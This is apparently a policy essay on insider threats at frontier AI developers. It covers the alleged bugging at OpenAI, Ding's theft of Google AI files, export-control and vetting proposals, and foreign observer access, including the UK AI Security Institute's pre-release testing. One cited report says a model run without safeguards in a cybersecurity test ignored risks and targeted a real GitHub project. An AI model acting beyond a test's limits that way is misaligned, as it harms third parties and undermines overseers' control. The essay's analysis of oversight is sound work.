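The FBI arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

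Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the case closely fits Kremer's point, since the recorder could capture much valuable information without access to any of these.

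In a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. They say he sorted the files by date, kept AI-generated transcripts of some and apparently uploaded others to Dropbox. They also found a photograph on his phone of what appears to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications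 ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

The two sides disagree about his connection to the Saudi government. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

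For now, the government is not accusing him of spying. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors told the court in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying that "there is no spy story" before the court at present. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, so more serious charges remain possible. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

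### The files from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running models.

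Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office.

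A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day for the trade-secret offences. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over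 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Ding case is good evidence that an insider can take a great deal of information without breaking in, because Google had given him access to it. It is much weaker evidence that states direct or coerce their citizens. Neither man stands convicted of spying for a government, and in both cases prosecutors describe someone pursuing opportunities at home rather than acting under a threat. Supporters of a bar can fairly answer that the motive makes little difference to the loss, since Google's designs would be just as useful to a Chinese company if Ding had only wanted to get rich.

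### Which rules would have covered the two men

Both men were US permanent residents. Alfozan got his green card in 2020, five years before OpenAI hired him, and his lawyers say he was close to becoming a citizen. Ding got his in 2021, the year before he began uploading files.

Therefore, neither man was a foreign person under export law at the time of the alleged or proven conduct, so stricter licensing would not have affected either case. The June order would not have covered either man inside the country. The deemed export rule could have applied to Ding only during his first two years or so at Google, before he got his green card. Sending controlled files to China would be an ordinary export, whoever sent them, but the rule on ordinary exports does not prevent an employee from seeing the files.

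| Rule | Ding, during the uploads | Alfozan, in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed export rule | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bar on everyone who is not a US citizen | Covered | Covered |
| Bar on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including green-card holders | Covered | Not covered |
| The same bar, but exempting green-card holders | Not covered | Not covered |

The two cases give little support to using export law to keep out disloyal insiders. They fit a rule based on citizenship better, but even that rule might not have prevented them. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of bugging a room that he already had no permission to use. If OpenAI had barred him only from its frontier models, he would still have been in the building. To prevent the alleged bugging, the company would have had to refuse to employ him, or at least keep him from working near its executives. If he had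 planted the recorder after becoming a US citizen, no rule about foreign nationals would have covered him.

Two cases also cannot show that foreign employees leak more often than Americans do. That would require comparing the number of leaks with the number of employees in each group. Nationality is still relevant, since Ding had a job offer from a Chinese company and Chinese investors to pitch to, and an engineer from Ohio would probably have had more trouble finding such partners. But an investigator could look for these connections in an individual, and many Chinese engineers do not have them.

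Kremer also wants scrutiny of contacts between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence agencies considered the Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia says that the contacts were not unusual and that such customers receive ordinary business information. This example has little to do with foreign staff, because barring foreign engineers from a developer's models would not affect whom its chief executive meets.

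### The rule at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for barring foreign nationals from frontier models is the ban at the Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, passed in December 2024, Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the areas of these laboratories that are closed to the public. The ban, which also covers the plants that make nuclear weapons, took effect in April 2025, and the department can waive it for individuals.

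This law is narrower than a bar on all foreigners. Congress named four governments it regards as hostile and a small group of sites, and left out laboratories such as SLAC that mostly do open science. A similar law for frontier developers would not stop the Indian engineer on an H-1B visa from working or the British evaluator from visiting. The Chinese observer could enter only if an official signed a waiver. Alfozan could have kept his job, because Saudi Arabia is not one of the four countries.

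The laboratory rule is probably the better model for someone who worries mainly about China. The pressure argument is strongest when a government is both hostile and able to coerce its citizens, and Canada seems unlikely to threaten a Canadian in this way. The drawback of the rule is that a Chinese intelligence service could recruit someone of another nationality.

Weapons laboratories are also an imperfect comparison for AI developers. The government owns the laboratories, and much of their work requires a clearance, which normally goes only to US citizens. Congress could therefore close them to four nationalities without removing most of the people who do the work. At a frontier developer, many of the employees a bar would exclude are already building the models.

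### What the view implies for observers

If access should depend on citizenship, a foreign observer has a weaker claim to it than a foreign employee. An employee might break his duty of confidentiality to the company, but an observer's job is to tell another government or an international body what he has found. Keeping the observer away from the weights and source code would not satisfy Kremer, because the observer would still learn which models the company was training and when it hoped to release them.

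A bar on all foreign nationals would exclude both the British evaluator and the Chinese observer, even though the developer may want the evaluator's help in finding dangerous flaws. A rule like the one at the weapons laboratories would admit the evaluator but require a waiver for the observer, so a future agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on an American official's willingness to sign one. Supporters of the bar might prefer to have American inspectors do the checking and share only their conclusions. That would require considerable trust from a Chinese government that had wanted to send its own observers.

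The worry about insiders applies less to observers. Alfozan and Ding were dangerous, if the charges against Alfozan are true, because their employers trusted them and did not know what they were doing. A company knows from the start whom an observer works for, and it can escort him, choose which rooms he enters and check his notes before he leaves. His government does not need to threaten his parents to get information from him, since reporting on the visit is his job. The worry about plans and partners remains, and how serious it is depends on how much the visit lets him see.

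### Whether a bar would drive talent abroad

Just Security's article makes the main practical objection, that shutting foreigners out would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. Kremer's general answer is that if America wants to lead the world on AI, "we have to put national security at the top". The best version of this answer is that preventing one serious theft would justify losing quite a few researchers. When a researcher leaves for a laboratory in Beijing, the United States loses her future work and China gains one able person who still has to build something, whereas an insider who hands over a model's weights gives China years of work by everybody at the company.

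That depends on how many thefts the bar would prevent, and the two cases suggest the number could be small. The departing researcher also takes what she knows with her. A sudden bar could send home hundreds of people who remember how the models work and now have a grievance against the United States. Supporters could reduce this problem by applying the bar only to new employees, or only to the few jobs that involve the weights.

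They could also exempt permanent residents and speed up green cards for the researchers the country most wants to keep. That would answer much of the objection about talent, since a gifted engineer could expect full access within a few years. But Ding and Alfozan both had green cards, so the exemption would have covered them both. Without the exemption, the bar would exclude people who have already settled in the United States and may soon be citizens.

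## The case for vetting foreign staff and licensing the hard cases

The main alternative to barring foreign staff is to let them work at frontier developers and to vet them more closely the more damage they could do. Khawam and Schnabel set out this view in their July 2026 Just Security article on vetting foreign talent. They want every developer whose foreign staff might handle controlled information to have a technology control plan, which states in writing who may access controlled technology and how the company screens people and logs their access. The developer would then apply for export licences only for the few people whose work requires them.

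Khawam and Schnabel accept much of the argument for barring foreign staff. They agree that an employee could misuse access to a frontier model, and they would probably exclude Chinese nationals from some tests altogether. But they think a person's conduct and contacts should normally count for more than nationality.

### What the talent figures count

Khawam and Schnabel's main argument against a bar is that American AI depends on people from abroad. They cite Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

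Neither figure counts foreign persons in the legal sense. The 70% includes someone born in Delhi who became a US citizen ten years ago, as well as an American who earned her doctorate at Oxford. The 38% includes people who studied in China and still work there, but leaves out Chinese citizens who went to college in Ohio. The article also cites the tracker for the claim that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That seems very high, given how many researchers work in China, and the article does not specify which group the percentage describes.

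Developers do not publish figures on where their staff come from, so outsiders cannot tell how many people a bar on foreign staff would remove. The national figures support only a weaker claim, that most people in the pool developers recruit from come from abroad. China is also competing for these researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and has pursued leading researchers who have no ties to the country.

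### Logging what the model answers

BIS looks for six things in a technology control plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might keep the drawings for a controlled engine part in a folder that only named employees can open, and log who opens it. Most of its foreign engineers would never need the folder, so they could work without a licence.

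A record of opened files would omit much of what matters at an AI developer. The Indian engineer could receive controlled technology without opening a restricted file, by asking an internal model the right question. Internal models are typically more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log employees' prompts to these models and the responses.

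The logs would discourage misuse, help the company find violations, and give it the evidence to report them voluntarily to the government. Reporting can affect the penalty, because the Bureau of Industry and Security holds it against a company if it deliberately decides not to disclose a significant possible violation, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. As an example of a large penalty, Upadhyay cites Boeing, which agreed to pay $51 million over export violations that included unauthorised transfers of defence data to foreign persons.

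However, by the time a reviewer sees in the log that the model explained how to build a controlled device, the engineer has read the explanation and the export has taken place. The log would also contain the controlled answer, so the company would need reviewers who are legally allowed to read it. The company would probably want to add automatic filters that block the most likely controlled answers before they reach a foreign person.

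### Who would face which checks

The proposal divides employees by what they can reach.

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without sensitive access | A check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted parties |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks | A review of the person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
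| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | The most rigorous review, adapted from the guidelines for security clearances |

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which covers organisations abroad that lawfully hold American defence items and employ people from third countries. Under that section, nationality alone does not prohibit access. The organisation can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen the employee for substantive contacts with certain countries, which include China but not India. Such contacts include regular travel to one of these countries, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, ongoing business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Section 126.18 does not permit a developer in California to show technical data to its own staff, but the developer can ask the same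 screening questions.

These questions can identify people whom a rule based on nationality would miss, such as a British engineer who flies to Shanghai every other month to see a business partner. They are less useful for a Chinese engineer who rings her parents every Sunday, because most Chinese citizens abroad presumably also have continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Her result would depend on how the reviewer weighs ordinary family contact, and a cautious reviewer might reject nearly everyone from China.

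For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel propose that developers draw on Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which contains the guidelines federal officials use to decide who should have a security clearance. A developer would weigh factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference (signs of favouring another country over the United States) and financial vulnerability. It would also use a detailed questionnaire and keep vetting people after they started the job. The SL5 Task Force, which has drafted a security standard for AI developers, proposes a similar system with increasingly strict levels of vetting, monitoring and access controls.

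The proposal is mostly about foreign persons, but its levels depend on access, so a developer could apply them to Americans too. A good reason to do so is that Ding and Alfozan both held green cards, so they would have passed the status check under a plan that vetted only foreign persons.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

A company can check a candidate's references and court records, but it needs the government to search intelligence files to see whether his business partner works for a foreign service. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), President Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June 2026. The memorandum raises the possibility that the government could help companies with such checks.

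Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, shared intelligence on threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems and better protection for data centres.

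The memorandum requires the officials to develop partnerships but lets them leave out vetting, so its wording is weaker than the pledge Khawam and Schnabel describe. Companies need not take part, and the memorandum gives them no enforceable rights. It also does not mention foreign employees, so an agency could use its findings to help a developer keep its foreign staff or to press for their removal.

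The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which runs the deemed export rules. If the National Security Agency looked into the Indian engineer and found nothing worrying, BIS could take this into account, but the memorandum would not oblige it to grant her employer a licence. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter shutting out foreign employees, whether or not anyone had vetted them.

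Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Applied to personnel, this principle would favour making vetting a regular government duty rather than help that agencies may choose to offer. A government investigator, unlike a developer in a hurry to hire a brilliant researcher, has no reason to overlook a doubtful answer on a questionnaire.

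The drawback is that the government would gain power over whom a developer employs. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models when it sent the June letter. A company in that position might reasonably fear that officials would be slow to approve its staff, and it could not easily tell whether the evidence or the dispute had caused a delay.

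### What employers may ask, and of whom

State law complicates vetting by the companies themselves. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers and get the candidate's written permission. The candidate may also request a copy of the report.

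These protections are sensible when someone applies to be an accountant, but they work badly when the report describes a suspected link to Chinese intelligence. Just Security cites testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage. He said the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it describes.

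Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the California procedures, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make it harder for a candidate to correct a mistake. An investigator might confuse her with someone of the same name, and she would never see the report that led to her rejection. People who are refused a security clearance can normally learn the reasons and appeal. A scheme for AI staff would need a similar process, which Khawam and Schnabel do not describe.

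Federal law also restricts what employers can do on their own initiative. 8 U.S.C. § 1324b forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum, and permanent residents who have not put off applying for citizenship. The export rules take their category of "protected individuals" from the same section.

The Indian engineer therefore has no protection against citizenship discrimination while she holds an H-1B. Once she has a green card, a developer generally cannot reject her for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it to. A developer that wanted to employ only US citizens on its frontier models would probably need the government to order it to.

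Employers have got into trouble by assuming that export law requires more than it does. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims about its export compliance checks. The department found that GM had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. Export law did not require this, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under its rules.

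A developer that vetted staff by asking only green-card holders about their relatives abroad would risk a similar complaint, and one that singled out employees of Chinese descent would risk a claim under the separate federal ban on discrimination by national origin. Asking everyone in a given job the same questions would be safer, and would also cover Americans with worrying contacts.

### A licence application for the Indian engineer

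Vetting does not replace an export licence where the law requires one. Suppose the Indian engineer's employer wants to move her to a team that uses controlled technology, and that the EAR require a licence to send this technology to India. The company first identifies the technology's export control classification number, a five-character code for the type of item. It then prepares an application for her alone. Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, lists what BIS has expected since it revised its guidance in 2024:

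- copies of her passport, visa, arrival record and work authorisation;
- a letter that describes the technology in detail, gives its classification number, names the address where she will receive it and explains why her job requires it;
- a résumé with her degrees, her previous jobs and the technical skills she gained in them, and any military service;
- the company's technology control plan.

BIS uses the résumé to judge whether she might divert the technology. It seeks recommendations from the Defense, Energy and State departments as appropriate, and sometimes from the intelligence agencies. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee made up of those three departments and Commerce. Officials at assistant secretary level can settle any remaining disputes. The committee reviewed 614 cases of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, and 45 of them went higher.

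The engineer has to stay away from the controlled work while she waits. If BIS approves the application, it can make the safeguards in the control plan a condition of the licence. The licence is valid only while she has a valid visa and permission to work, so a lapsed visa would end her access to the technology even if nobody had doubts about her. Each year the company must report that her immigration and employment status has not changed, and it must produce its compliance procedures if BIS asks. These restrictions and reporting duties end when she gets a green card.

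The Commerce Department can change a licence's conditions after the reviewing agencies have agreed to the licence. GAO, Congress's audit office, has recommended that Commerce consult those agencies before doing so, and Commerce agreed.

The licensing procedure suits a controlled engine part better than an AI model. A manufacturer can describe the part in its application, but a developer cannot list every answer its unreleased model might give. The developer would probably have to describe the subject of the foreign tester's work, such as a certain class of cyberattack tools, and limit her tests to that subject. If the model produced something outside that subject unprompted, the licence might not cover it.

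### How many licences BIS grants, and how fast

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The report calls this expeditious against a legal benchmark of 90 days, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the reviews.

Two years earlier, in fiscal year 2023, BIS was faster and handled more cases, processing 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It approved 85% of them, denied 2% and returned the other 13% without a decision. The low denial rate therefore understates the risk to an employer, because an engineer whose application is returned without a decision still cannot start the work.

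These totals cover licences of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with foreign staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has compiled separate statistics on deemed export licences for 2018 to 2022. According to an older BIS report, the bureau approved 777 licences for China in fiscal year 2002, and 40% of them, or about 310, were for deemed exports. That figure is too old to indicate how many Chinese engineers get licences today, but it shows that BIS once approved hundreds of deemed export licences for Chinese nationals in a single year.

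Companies that trade with China are unhappy with the current pace of export licensing. In a survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30% of respondents believed that BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies. The council lobbies for easier trade. Its members also deal with an unusually difficult destination, so their experience may be worse than that of a developer with an Indian employee. Most of the slowdown came before the present administration, since the average licensing time had already reached 60 days in 2024.

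The number of applications helps to explain why Khawam and Schnabel want to reserve licences for hard cases. If five developers each had 1,000 foreign employees, and the government required a licence for all of them, as the June order did for Anthropic's, the 5,000 applications would equal about a sixth of all those BIS processed in 2025. If a control plan reduced the number of employees who needed licences to 40 at each company, the 200 applications would be less than 1%.

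### What changes for a Chinese engineer

A Chinese engineer on an H-1B can do most jobs at a developer on the same terms as her Indian colleague, because most jobs involve no controlled technology. When a job does involve it, her employer will have to apply for a licence more often, because licence exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. The employer may still get a licence under the EAR, and a clean record and a good control plan should help.

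Chinese nationals would probably not get licenses under the ITAR, because the State Department has a policy of denial. Since a developer cannot always tell which regulations will cover a model's answer, Khawam and Schnabel conclude that it may have to keep Chinese nationals away from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, but not from the models in general. For this work, nationality decides the matter however careful the vetting, even under a proposal that prefers to judge individuals.

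The government has been surprisingly lenient about Chinese nationals in another sensitive industry, chipmaking. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the technology for making them. Licence applications to send the controlled items there faced a presumption of denial. But BIS left deemed exports out of the new requirement, so American companies did not need a licence under it to show the technology to Chinese employees in the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that this could let the technology reach China's military.

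BIS had made the exception because officials judged that the benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully pass the technology on. The public comments that BIS then requested generally supported the exception. Companies said that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment and force them to remove experienced employees from their work. The government had therefore accepted an argument close to Khawam and Schnabel's for technology that it considered important to Chinese military power.

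The exception also shows the weakest part of their proposal. BIS relied partly on companies to control access themselves, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that senior officials admitted BIS had no programme for assessing whether those controls worked. BIS replied that companies have good reason to be careful, since a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution. It eventually agreed to do more to reduce the risk, and planned to contact the companies concerned.

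Licences had been neglected too. GAO found in 2002 that the Commerce Department needed a programme to monitor whether employers kept to the conditions in deemed export licences, and reported in 2011 that it still had none. A senior BIS official later said that the department had carried out the 2002 recommendations, but the inspector general did not verify this. A developer's control plan could be well written and still go unenforced for years. Khawam and Schnabel include self-evaluation in the plan, but regular inspections by someone outside the company would give the government much more reason to trust it.

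### Pressure that begins after the vetting

The strongest reason for preferring a bar was that an investigator cannot detect a threat that nobody has made yet. A Chinese researcher may pass every check when she joins a developer, and the police may visit her parents in Wuhan three years later. Khawam and Schnabel do not discuss this case directly, but parts of their proposal are relevant to it.

Continuous vetting might detect some consequences of the pressure, such as unexplained money or a sudden trip to China. It would probably miss the threat itself, because the researcher's mother could pass it on during their usual Sunday call, and no bank or travel record would show it.

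A reviewer can also consider at the start whether a person's relatives abroad could become a means of pressure, as the foreign influence part of SEAD-4 requires. A developer using this test could refuse a researcher access to the weights because her parents live in Wuhan, without suspecting her of anything. The test is fairer than a rule about passports in one respect, since it treats a naturalised American with parents in Wuhan the same way. But a developer that applied it strictly would exclude most Chinese nationals from the most sensitive jobs, much like the bar that the two authors oppose, while one that applied it loosely would let through some people who were open to coercion.

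The access controls are a better answer because they work whatever the employee's motive. If the researcher cannot copy the weights without a second person's approval, the police in Wuhan gain little by threatening her parents. Logs of her questions to the model could reveal an unusual series about a project she doesn't work on. A reviewer of such logs might have noticed Alfozan's alleged questions to Codex about Saudi meetings. Neither measure would stop the researcher from describing what she had learned at work by phone, so some risk would remain for research ideas and company plans.

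Much would also depend on whether a Chinese employee whose parents in China are threatened reports the threat. If she expects to lose her job for reporting it, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the company will go on trusting her. A developer could promise to move anyone in this position to less sensitive work on the same pay, and ask the FBI to help. A general bar on Chinese nationals would exclude her, but American employees with parents in China could face the same threat and would still need that promise.

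## The case for admitting foreign observers by agreement

Supporters of foreign observers would let some people into frontier developers because those people work for another government. They expect that government to believe its own observer more readily than an assurance from the US government. People who want to bar foreign staff and people who want to vet them, by contrast, both focus on the risk that foreign nationality can pose.

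If the United States and China agreed that neither country's developers would train a model above a certain size, the Commerce Department could certify every month that American companies were complying. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, because the US government might benefit if an American company secretly broke the limit. They would give more weight to a report from a Chinese observer, who would have no obvious reason to cover up an American breach. The US government would presumably want its own observer at Chinese data centres for the same reason, and it may have to let a Chinese observer into an office in San Francisco in return.

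The Indian engineer is also foreign, but she could not do this job because she works for the developer and has promised to keep its secrets.

A friendly government has other reasons to send an observer. Britain mainly wants to find out what a new model could do to British computer networks before criminals do. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, describes the UK AI Security Institute's test of a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The model took five hours and 18 minutes, and about $50 of computing, to solve a cyberattack test that the institute had planned to use for several months. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences urgently. The British government might well have moved more slowly if its only evidence had been a report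 from OpenAI.

### What the proposals ask for

In the autumn of 2026, organisations that evaluate models published several plans for placing independent researchers inside AI developers. The plans were not designed for foreign government officials, but they give a fair idea of what a resident observer would need.

In September, frontier developers promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, builds on that promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo wants each developer to make specific safety claims, and the evaluators to test those claims and publish the results.

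In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as a company employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools.

European Union law already lets officials demand access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the EU's AI Office can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator. European law also does not override US export rules, so if the office asked a company in California for controlled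 source code, the company would still have to check whether sending it to Brussels required a US licence.

RUSI would like governments and companies to agree on common rules for who gets access to frontier models, when and how. It thinks the present arrangements leave each developer to bargain alone with Washington and give other countries little say. Some of those countries may respond by building their own models or relying on Chinese ones that anyone can download.

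The plans for resident evaluators deal with secrecy mainly by letting evaluators see more than they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company would instead show this material to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

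A confidentiality agreement is a sensible way to address the worry about trade secrets, but it cannot replace an export licence, because export law applies to what a foreign evaluator reads as well as to what they publish. The agreement may, however, persuade the government to grant a licence.

### Britain's access, model by model

Testing by the UK AI Security Institute is the closest existing practice to a foreign observer. The British government set up the institute in 2023, and developers voluntarily let it test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to make such agreements. The institute's record in 2026 was good until September.

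| Model | Release | Tested by the institute before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes, including its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | Yes |

The June order interrupted this work. Britain asked for an exemption during the shutdown, but the British evaluator had to wait until the Commerce Department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. The institute soon resumed work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute and Anthropic published a joint review in October of a July cybersecurity test, in which the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

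Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access. (ITPro calls the April model Mythos 5, but it was Mythos Preview.) British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

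Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic did this. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said that the company had declined to submit the model, which suggests the choice was its own. Two weeks later, a Politico report suggested that the White House had influenced the decision. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic appeared to have complied. Its announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the government to admit more partners, including foreign ones.

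Export law probably doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 had ended two months earlier, and nobody has reported a new one for Mythos 5.1. The White House made a request rather than imposing a licence requirement, and a senior official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. But Anthropic has not said that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, and it declined to comment to Politico.

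The institute did test GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release in September, in the same weeks that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Yet the official told Politico that the White House had followed its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Both can be true if the US government tested Astra first and then let OpenAI share it, but the public evidence does not establish this. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, cited Astra to reassure a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that his staff had not received Anthropic's latest model but said they still tested some of the world's most capable systems before release.

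A British official confirmed the White House request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed the request. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

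Narayan's caution seems justified. Within five months, the British evaluator lost access under an export order, regained it, lost access to one company's model for reasons that are still unclear, and regained that access after ministers lobbied Washington. Britain is a close US ally, and an observer from a rival state would need firmer terms. A limit on training would be worth little to China if a phone call from the White House could shut out its observer for the month in which an American company was breaking that limit.

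Britain's experience is also only a partial guide, because the institute tests models but does not check what companies are doing. Testing a nearly finished model can show whether it writes malicious code, but not whether the company is training a much larger one in another building.

### The White House framework that nobody outside can read

The request about British testing came while the administration was privately developing a voluntary testing scheme for frontier models, which President Trump had ordered in June in Executive Order 14409. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed that the framework for the scheme was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies, but had given no details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported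 that the administration had still not published the framework.

According to RUSI's article, the executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the scheme covers, and lets the US government see a covered model before any other "trusted partner" does. A foreign government therefore cannot tell from public documents whether the scheme covers a particular model or when it would get to see that model.

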